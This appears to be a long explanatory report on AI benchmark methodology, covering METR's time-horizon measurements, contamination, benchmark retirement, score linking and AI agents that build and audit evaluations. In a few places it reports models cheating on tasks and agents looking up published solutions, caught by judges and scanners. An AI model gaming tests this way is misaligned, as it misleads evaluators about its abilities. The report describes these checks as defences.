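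The 4 hours in a 4-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can recognize tasks like the ones it always solves can rely on it for those tasks more than the horizon suggests.

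### How the suite grew and the models outgrew it

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if its suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, graders had errors or models could cheat.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
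| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of an early GPT-4 model | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The added long tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, although the upper end of the new confidence interval is still more than four times the lower end. They also lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so progress since 2023 looked faster even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It points out that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, but that interval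 allows for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share most of their tasks, a shift this large suggests that the trend depends on which tasks METR includes.

The table's figures for newer models are also slightly too high. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR calculates these intervals by resampling. It groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. It then draws families, tasks and runs at random from its data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. The interval is wide mainly because there are few tasks, so running the same ones again does little to narrow it.

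A handful of long tasks gives only a rough estimate of a model's horizon. If a model solves three of five 16-hour tasks, its success rate is 60%, but the 95% interval for its true rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%. With a slope of 0.6, a rate of 15% at 16 hours implies a horizon of about 2 hours, and a rate of 95% implies one of more than 400 hours. The model's results on shorter tasks would rule out the lowest horizons but do little to rule out the highest, because a model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon would both solve most 1-hour tasks. If the model solved 60 of 100 16-hour tasks instead, the interval for its true rate would be about 50% to 70%.

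Timing people on that many long tasks takes even longer than building them. About half of the contractors' attempts succeeded, so METR would need about six attempts to get three successful times for a task. At 8 hours per attempt, doing this for the 26 long tasks that lack measured times would take about 1,250 hours, half as long as all the timing for the original suite. Tasks of 16 or 30 hours would take even more time.

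Models reached the top of the suite within months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. In May METR gave the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours", and added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included three incompatible values, none of which METR considered robust. The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because it falls among shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

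METR published its next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one of these, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks make the suite more like real research, but human times for the longest of them will be even harder to measure.

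### Estimated times

Even before that update, much of the scale relied on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks, because METR had no valid human times or too few successes. Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, 26 (84%) lack measured times.

When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found evidence that time estimates can mislead. The benchmark's reviewers had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. For the easiest repairs, these estimates were well below the times METR's contractors needed. Low estimates for easy tasks shorten the horizons of weak models, which solve mainly those tasks, more than the horizons of strong models, so progress looks faster. Horizons seemed to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143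 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

ErnestScribbler tested how much uncertainty about human times affects METR's results by accounting for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times. This made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

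This supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. If all the human completion times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the growth rate stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The trend is less reliable if the error varies with task length, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if the strongest contractors took the hardest tasks, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. METR's public data isn't enough to tell whether they did.

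### Whether longer means harder

The method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They still assumed that longer tasks are harder, but replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for the models than 2-minute ones.

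A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The time people spend on instructions and submission may explain part of this difference. Kwa and colleagues at METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks may therefore differ in human time mainly because one has longer instructions.

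Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted held-out results more accurately than the straight-line version did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters most when comparing models in the flat region, such as GPT-4, whose horizon they put at 4 minutes, with slightly better ones. It also shows what to check before reporting a single number from a new time-based scale.

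### Contractors and experienced staff

METR's contractors were skilled, but they didn't know the code they were working on. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own codebases and compared contractors' times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A harder issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes.

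By this measure, a model with a 4-hour horizon can do tasks that would take an experienced maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. Five issues from one codebase are too few to establish the ratio, and the ratio is probably lower for work that needs little background. The models' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

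METR accepts the point and describes the horizon as a comparison with someone who has little or no prior context, such as a new employee or a freelancer. An employer can use it in that sense, but it is misleading to divide a job into pieces that would take an experienced employee 4 hours and assume that the model can do half of them.

### From clean tasks to real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program scores each one, few penalize a single mistake, and none involve dealing with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has since measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting points.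 It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single figure such as "4 hours" therefore applies only to the kinds of tasks used to measure it.

Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do, even in AI research, where METR's tasks should be most relevant. He uses figures companies have published about their staff's use of AI. On his reading, models at Google complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and models at OpenAI complete 80% of tasks that would take about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

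OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. A rough fit of METR's formula to these two rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's adjusted figure. The gentler slope makes the 80% horizon an eighth of the 50% one. In real work, success seems to depend less on a task's length and more on other things. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

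Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's chart as a forecast of office work, and METR makes the same point. But much of the gap between METR's horizons and the companies' data comes from differences in how they were measured. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold. Naam also compares the companies' data with extrapolated horizons, because METR hadn't measured the newest models. The rest of the gap probably reflects messier tasks and stricter standards of success. In METR's study of maintainers, described in the section on code, one model's horizon differed sixfold depending on whether tests or maintainers judged its patches.

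### People as the test for admitting a task

METR uses people mainly to measure how hard a task is. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of puzzles that people can solve without special training, uses human testers to decide which puzzles to include. In its earlier versions, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested puzzles on over 400 members of the public. A puzzle could enter the sets used for scoring only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts.

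ARC-AGI's rule tends to remove the kind of wrong answers that Humanity's Last Exam's filter kept. The rule works like blind independent solving, and the answers are hard to guess because a solver has to get every square of the grid right. If models then fail a puzzle, the evaluator knows that it has a solution ordinary people can find.

The rule is easier to pass when more people try each puzzle. A puzzle that a fifth of the public could solve would have a 4% chance of passing with two testers and a 62% chance with ten. The rule therefore shows that some people can solve each puzzle, not that most can. METR used a similar filter, removing five of its original 71 single-step tasks because more than one person had failed them. It also required that someone complete each of the longer tasks at least once, but it often used its own staff for this and left their times out of the baseline.

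An admission rule like ARC-AGI's makes the human score 100% by design, because it is the score of the group as a whole. The average person in the ARC-AGI-2 tests solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried. A system that scores 70% is therefore ahead of the average person but well behind the group, so a report that gives only one of these baselines can make the result look like a success or a failure.

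## Revising, protecting and retiring a benchmark

Models have outgrown other task suites besides METR's. Any popular benchmark becomes less useful over time because models improve, tasks leak into training data and the underlying software changes. Someone has to notice these problems, fix the ones that can be fixed and decide when to retire the benchmark.

### How a benchmark wears out

Individual tasks saturate before the total score does. CritPt is a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions. When its second version came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 questions in all five attempts, so those questions couldn't distinguish between the seven. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, therefore scores models on only the other 40. A model that solves 72% of those 40 and all 30 excluded questions would get 84% on the full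 set. If two models both solve all 30 excluded questions, an 11-point gap on the 40 becomes a gap of about 6 points on all 70.

Dropping solved tasks, like filtering new questions against models, increases the share of reference answers that are wrong. Scores can also saturate well below 100%, as on SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tests limit them to about 84%.

A contaminated model typically does better on tasks it could have seen than on equally hard tasks it couldn't have. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 published tasks and 62% of 500 private ones. The standard error of that 8-point gap is about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If every other model shows the same gap, the published tasks are probably easier, but if only this one does, its training data probably included some of them.

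Changes in software and models are the least visible reason benchmarks deteriorate. A correct solution that used to pass starts to fail, or the same model gets a different score on a second run. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has several examples. The company dropped a few command-line tasks because outside software they needed had stopped working properly. It replaced two AI judges after their developers withdrew the models. It also raised a time limit from 60 to 300 seconds after finding that correct but slow scientific code was failing.

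A benchmark's limits may need revising as new models come out. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500 on *SWE Atlas*, its benchmark of questions about large codebases. It announced the change in a dated notice on the benchmark's page. Without the notice, readers could not know that part of a newer model's lead might come from the extra steps.

### What the maintainers of inspect_evals learned

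*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, the shared collection of benchmarks for the Inspect framework. By then the collection held more than 70 evaluations, most of them published by other researchers and rewritten by contributors to run in Inspect.

The maintainers organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, scoring and checks. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began and the code afterwards. Volunteers worked in pairs and tested each other's versions on part of the data. Someone also read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks, because a failure caused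 by a broken tool can be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

To check a new version, contributors ran frontier models on it and compared the scores with the published ones. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because the original researchers often hadn't published details such as the exact model endpoint or the randomness setting. Contributors had to repeat the manual tests whenever someone updated an evaluation.

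Contributors couldn't always afford to run the whole benchmark, so many used a random subset that cost at most $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare cases. The noise is large enough to undermine the check. If the tolerance means 5 percentage points, the published score is 70% and the subset has 100 questions, a faultless version would miss the target about a quarter of the time. A version with a fault that lowers the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. With around 320 questions, a faultless version would miss the target only about 5% of the time.

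Their advice on repeated runs starts with a pilot in which a model answers 100 random questions ten times each. The evaluator calculates how much the answers to one question vary from run to run, averaged over all the questions, and how much the questions' average scores differ from one another. The number of runs, *K*, is large enough when

(average variance within questions) / *K* ≪ (variance between questions)

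where ≪ means "much smaller than". Suppose the two variances are 0.08 and 0.16. On a 100-question benchmark, the standard error of the score would be 4.9 points with one run, 4.2 with four and 4.1 with ten, and no number of runs would bring it below 4. Further runs cost money and change almost nothing. An evaluator who can get more questions should spend the money on those instead, since one run on 400 questions gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the same number of answers as four runs on 100.

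Abbas and colleagues also recommend comparing two models question by question. Suppose one model solves 700 of 1,000 questions and another solves 730 of the same 1,000. If the evaluator treats the results as independent, the difference is 3 percentage points plus or minus 4, which could be luck. If the models disagree on only 90 questions and the second is right on 60 of those, the evaluator can instead use the paired standard error, which is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by √1,000. This narrows the interval to plus or minus 1.9 points, so the lead is probably real. The paired calculation requires no further testing, but it does require the result for every question.

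### Protecting the tasks

A builder can slow contamination in several ways, and most of them make the benchmark harder for outsiders to use or check.

| Protection | How it works | What it costs outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Only the builder and chosen testers hold them | They can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test |
| Marker string | A unique string in every file lets developers filter the files out of training data | Nothing |
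| Regular renewal | The builder adds tasks written after the models' training data ends | Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable |
| Restricted access | Testers send responses to the builder's server, which grades them | They can't check the answers or the grader |

Marker strings, often called canary strings, let the whole benchmark stay public, but they work only if developers filter their training data for them and people who copy the tasks copy the string too. The string also makes published solutions easier for agents to find. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* instructs the judge that looks for cheating to fail an agent that finds a published solution by searching for the benchmark's canary string.

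Benchmarks based on annual exams get new questions every year for free. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition, with the 2025 papers. But each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so each question is worth over 3 percentage points, and one year's papers may be harder than another's. Artificial Analysis dropped AIME from its index in January 2026.

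Private tasks can still leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the tasks there and trust the developer not to keep them. Keeping tasks private also doesn't help if their solutions are already public. The coding company Cognition keeps the 132 tasks of its FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark private, but they involve open-source projects whose fixes are online, and the agents have internet access. A scanner therefore checks each attempt and gives it a zero if the agent looked up the project's solution.

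A grading server makes every tester dependent on the builder. When CritPt's builders made their grader more robust in November 2026, Artificial Analysis had to regrade every model. Abbas and colleagues found that each private benchmark had its own access rules, which made it hard to get results for inspect_evals. They call for one trusted, central procedure for maintaining private tasks and giving evaluators access to them.

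### Secret tasks and public procedures

Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that builders should keep live tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train on them or tune models to the format. They think builders should publish nearly everything about how they work, so that others can hold them to account. This includes their methods, who runs the benchmark, the experts' credentials, the tests for contamination and how close the benchmark is to saturation. They also want the organisation that runs the benchmark to be independent of the companies it evaluates, because it can favour one company just by choosing which tasks to include.

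The obvious objection to keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Esposito and Zhang's economic model of how benchmarks lose value doesn't address this objection, because they assume that publishing tasks increases contamination and has no other effect. With the mistakes that readers would find left out, the model could only have shown that publication does harm.

Experience supports the objection. Humanity's Last Exam published its questions, and within six months an outside group reported that many of the answers contradicted the literature. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and Epoch AI's own review revealed the scale of the errors only after about 18 months. The comparison isn't quite fair, since errors in research mathematics are harder to spot. Competitors also have a reason to look for flaws in public tasks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve,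 which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, examined SWE-Bench Pro and found that the tasks' containers included the accepted solutions. Datacurve stood to gain from the finding, but anyone could check it by opening the containers.

Builders can reduce the conflict by publishing a random sample of tasks and no longer counting them towards scores. If outsiders check 100 sample tasks carefully and find no errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3%. Artificial Analysis does something similar with AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and false answers. In October 2026 it published a new subset, chosen so that models score about the same on it as on the private questions. That subset may not have the same error rate as the private questions, so a random sample is better for estimating errors. Builders can also pay independent experts to audit the private tasks, and release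 tasks after retiring them.

### What a new component does to a ranking

Many people see benchmark results only through an index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. An index can change a great deal when its publisher replaces one component.

Artificial Analysis launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 as the average of three tests. In June, it replaced one of them, a version of SWE-Bench Pro, with DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. Suppose its other two scores were 80 and 84, and it scored 64 on DeepSWE. Its index score would rise from (31 + 80 + 84) / 3 = 65 to (64 + 80 + 84) / 3 = 76. It would gain 11 points without any change to the model, and could overtake a rival whose scores on Pro and DeepSWE were equal.

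The swap replaced a test with many faulty tasks, but it also changed what the index measured. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that people write new problems and tests for DeepSWE instead of collecting past repairs. Its instructions are shorter than Pro's, and its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code. If a model does better on DeepSWE, the index score can't show whether that is because the grading is fairer or because the model is better at building features than at repairing bugs.

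FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in the index after four months. By November the index was on its eighth version. Two of the original three tests were still there, but both had changed. Terminal-Bench had gone from version 2.0 to version 4.1, which has harder tasks. The other was a set of questions about codebases. Artificial Analysis had renamed it, switched it from partial credit to all-or-nothing scoring, changed its AI judge and reworded 127 of its 1,306 grading criteria. Index scores from May and November are therefore not directly comparable.

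The company's broader Intelligence Index has changed in similar ways. VentureBeat reports that its top score fell from 73 to 50 or below in January 2026 because harder tests had replaced saturated ones. Version 5, in October, also widened the measured gap between the leader and open models, whose files anyone can download. In the previous version, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. The best open model in version 5 was 12 points behind, but its developer hadn't yet released the files. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind.

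The published scores show that much of the 12-point gap comes from the two new benchmarks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which each count for 15% of the index. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, beat the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode. These differences contribute about 6.5 points to the gap (0.15 × 25 + 0.15 × 18). Perhaps open models had a real weakness that the old tests missed, either because the tests were too easy or because the models had trained on them. Or perhaps the new tests stress skills that the open models' developers had neglected. Someone who reads only the headline might think that open models got worse in October.

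### Linking old and new scores

The remedy is to run the same systems on both versions. Suppose three systems give these results:

| System | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 45% |
| C | 80% | 60% |

Each point on the old version corresponds to 1.5 points on the new one, and the results fit

new = 1.5 × old − 60

Suppose last year's best system scored 72% on the old version and this year's scores 55% on the new one. A score of 55% on the new version corresponds to (55 + 60) / 1.5, or about 77%, on the old one, so this year's best system is about 5 points better than last year's, even though its raw score is lower.

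A fourth system, not used to fit the line, can test it. If that system scored 75% on the old version, the line predicts 52.5% on the new one. An actual score of 50% would suggest that conversions are good to within a few points, while 20% would suggest that the versions measure different things, in which case no formula can convert one score into the other. GPT-5.5's jump between SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE suggests that those two benchmarks also measure different things, unless most other systems jumped by a similar amount.

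A straight line also fails near the ends of the scale, where a score of 96% on the new version would convert to an impossible 104% on the old one. Item response theory avoids this with its S-shaped curve, and it can link many benchmarks at once, even if no system has taken them all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this type to place AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale. When every system scores low on a new benchmark, the method treats the benchmark as hard and leaves its estimates of the systems roughly unchanged. Epoch AI uses this method in its Capabilities Index and fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Artificial Analysis launched its own linked scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5.

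School exams use the same mathematics but usually link editions by repeating a few questions. datamager, who writes a personal newsletter, points out that repeated questions would leak into AI training data, and uses old models as the fixed points instead. The resulting scale is built from Artificial Analysis's scores, and old results on it don't change when a new test is added. The code isn't public, so nobody else can check the results. In mid-2026, the scale showed the best open model closer to the leader than at any time since 2023. But the scale relied on the tests in the index at the time, and linking them couldn't reveal a weakness in open models that they missed.

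Linking scores from a benchmark's old and new versions requires access to the old systems, and developers withdraw models, so builders should save every response. When new verifiers came out for Terminal-Bench in November 2026, Artificial Analysis used them to grade the output it had saved from earlier runs. Saved responses are enough when only the grader changes, but the old systems would have to attempt any new tasks.

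### When to retire a benchmark, and how to label scores

The newsletter Datamager considers a benchmark saturated once it expects the best models to score above 90% on it, and would replace any test likely to reach that point within six months. It estimated when six of the tests in the Intelligence Index would become saturated, and found that one already was and two would last beyond 2028. By the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced all six. Saturation is only one reason to replace a test, and a benchmark whose faults keep every model below 84% would never reach the 90% threshold.

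A builder should stop using a benchmark to compare leading systems if any of these is true and a repair would cost more than a replacement:

- The best systems differ by less than repeated runs of one system do.
- Most of the leading systems' remaining failures turn out, on inspection, to be errors in the tasks or the grader.
- Systems do clearly better on the published tasks than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.
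- Known correct solutions no longer pass, or nobody can obtain the grader or software that produced the earlier scores.
- Nobody has the time or money to investigate reported errors.

A benchmark that is too easy for the best systems may still suit weaker ones. Most of the open models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so an easier test would separate them better. The company still runs IFBench, a test of following instructions, on new models, although the results no longer count towards its index. Its documentation lists other tests as retired or gives the test that replaced them.

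Every published score needs a version number, which should change whenever the tasks, grader, harness or limits do. It is useful to change the first digit when old and new scores aren't comparable, and a later digit when the builder has made a repair and regraded all earlier results. The label should also name any subset, since "72% on CritPt" could refer to 70 questions or to the hardest 40. Some labels need a further note. For example, a Terminal-Bench 4.1 score can include a few verdicts from version 4.0, which are kept when the new verifiers can't grade an attempt.

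Old results should stay online under their old labels. Artificial Analysis no longer displays its past leaderboards, so datamager had to recover them from the Internet Archive.

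## Having AI systems build and check evaluations

Many benchmarks become less useful over time because nobody has time to repair them. AI agents can now do some of this work cheaply. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, describe agents that build software-engineering tasks, with environments and expected results, in an average of 36 minutes and for $0.79 each. They caution that a task can run without being valid. Designing a whole evaluation is harder, because the agent must also choose what to ask, how to grade the answers and how to combine the results.

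### Building a substitute for 14 benchmarks

In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to build a cheap substitute for 14 established benchmarks in coding, professional work and reasoning, including GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified. A developer who tests many versions of a model can't afford to run all of these on each one, so a short evaluation that gave similar results would be useful.

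Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs. It could reuse public tasks or write new ones. It had to submit at least 100 questions, with graders and a rule for turning the results into one score for each of the three fields. Zhang and colleagues then ran each submission on 13 models. During the design stage, agents could test their questions on only four of those models and see published scores for only six of the 14 benchmarks.

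Zhang and colleagues compared the submissions with the established benchmarks in two ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the new evaluation puts in the same order as the benchmark does, with a tie counting as half. An evaluation that gives every model the same score gets 50%. The other measure, agreement in score, also requires the scores to have the same level and spread:

agreement in score = 100 × 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²)

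Here *x* stands for the models' scores on the new evaluation and *y* for their scores on the benchmark. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on the benchmark, and 60%, 70% and 80% on the new evaluation. Pairwise agreement is 100%, but agreement in score is only 22, because the new scores are too high and too close together.

No evaluation could score perfectly on either measure, because the benchmarks' results conflict. Six models averaged 88% on one coding benchmark and under 1% on another, so a single coding score can't match both. Some benchmarks also rank the same two models in opposite orders, which limits pairwise agreement to 91%.

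For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had a program draw 120 public tasks at random. People had chosen the 16 sources, the number of tasks from each and the graders, so this sample reflected a good deal of human judgment.

| Builder | Pairwise agreement | Agreement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 74.9% | 22.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.6% | 18.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.5% | 22.8 |
| Random sample from sources people chose | 68.3% | 13.1 |
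| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.8% | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 21.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.7% | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.3% | 17.0 |

The ninth agent, Claude Fable 5, built an evaluation that used up its budget before testing every model. The random sample has results for only 12 of the 13 models. On those 12, Grok's evaluation scored 7.8 points higher than the random sample in pairwise agreement and Kimi's scored 5.9 points higher, while Astra's and Fable 5.1's leads were under one point. In coding, the random sample ordered 75% of pairs correctly, more than any agent's evaluation did. In professional work, it ordered only 60% correctly, compared with 82% for Kimi's evaluation.

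Each agent made only one attempt, so Grok may be a better builder than Sol or may just have been lucky. The 13 models range from small open models to the best commercial ones. Agreement would probably be lower for the nearly identical versions a developer has to compare when improving a model.

A bigger limit is that the experiment scores evaluations by how closely they agree with existing benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has many wrong answers, and SWE-bench Verified has many unfair tests. An evaluation that measured ability better than these benchmarks would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The experiment therefore shows how well agents can make a cheaper copy of existing benchmarks, but gives little evidence about whether they can improve on them.

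### Where the agents' designs failed

Grok's evaluation cost $8.63 to run on all the models, while Fable 5.1's cost $109 with only three more questions. Grok first tried hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but models used up their answer allowance before answering, so it switched to short programs and numerical problems that a program could grade.

Grok then searched for question weights that would reproduce the results it could see. Six of its 20 questions on professional work received 94% of the weight, and GPT-5.5, Astra and Sol all scored 100% in that field. Grok's questions were useful, but fitting the weights to a few known scores made its evaluation worse. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weights, using the same answers from 12 models, overall agreement in score rose from 22 to 37, well above that of every submitted evaluation, and pairwise agreement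 barely changed.

Astra wrote eight spreadsheet tasks, and 46 of the 96 responses to them reached the length limit without a final answer. Removing these tasks would still have lowered pairwise agreement in professional work by almost 13 points. The tasks may have separated the models partly by how briefly each one works, which could help to predict a ranking but is different from skill with spreadsheets.

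DeepSeek favoured questions that were easy to grade. One question asked for a count of letters but also gave the required answer. Most models scored close to the maximum on DeepSeek's coding and professional tasks, so those scores did little to distinguish between the models.

The agents also fixed some real faults. In one of Astra's trial runs, a model lost a point for leaving out an average that the rubric required but the question didn't ask for, so Astra added it to the question. Astra later loosened a rubric that accepted only one design for an open-ended task. GLM-5.3 corrected wrong numerical answers. Each of these faults has also appeared in published benchmarks built by people.

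### What other systems automated

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of topics and the writing of questions and answers, for about $15 a run. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics, writes 50 questions on each, tests a model on them and uses the results to look for harder topics. After the last round, the program picks a topic whose questions are difficult, spread models' scores widely and rank models differently from existing benchmarks.

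That last aim is the opposite of EvalResearchBench's. On questions about Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production, Google's Gemini Pro ranked 16th, although it averaged sixth on existing economics tests. If the gap is real, a broad economics score would not show it. But searching for difficult topics, like filtering questions against models, may favour topics with wrong reference answers.

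*BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) automated more of the process. One agent plans the benchmark, another generates tasks, a third checks them and a fourth builds the grader. All four use GPT-4o, and a human developer reviews the plan and the code. The team built one benchmark of 2,000 scheduling problems and another of 2,000 long writing tasks. A program confirms that each scheduling problem has a suitable meeting time. For the writing tasks, an AI model judges whether the instructions are clear and compatible. People checked 50 tasks of each kind and found that the model's judgments were right 86% to 96% of the time for scheduling and 76% to 96% for writing, depending on the check.

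*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write benchmark questions. The models wrote 16,669 questions from summaries of existing benchmarks in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. Automatic checks rejected 3.5% of the questions by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those by a Qwen3 model. Models that were better at answering questions were only somewhat better at writing them, so the model with the highest test scores may not write the best test. The rank correlation was about 0.37, a rough figure because so few models took part. When more of a model's questions were rejected, its remaining questions also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones.

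### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor can read a task's instructions, reference solution and tests together, run the code and look for contradictions. It can do this for every task in a benchmark, which few human reviewers have time for. Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, for example, exposed errors that earlier human reviewers had missed.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that can audit 50 complex tasks with five AI models for under $15. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a scientific programming benchmark, and the benchmark's builders later confirmed them. Some of the defects had made tasks impossible to solve. On BIXBench, a computational biology benchmark, its findings exactly matched 83.3% of the corrections that experts had made independently. But BenchGuard's confidence ratings are not calibrated, so a finding it marks as certain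 may still be wrong, and experts have to review the results.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger audit, in which an agent checked tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged critical problems in over a quarter of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing hard tasks that were wrongly flagged would also raise scores, so the increase doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. Expert reviews of the findings and other people's independent reports of problems are better evidence.

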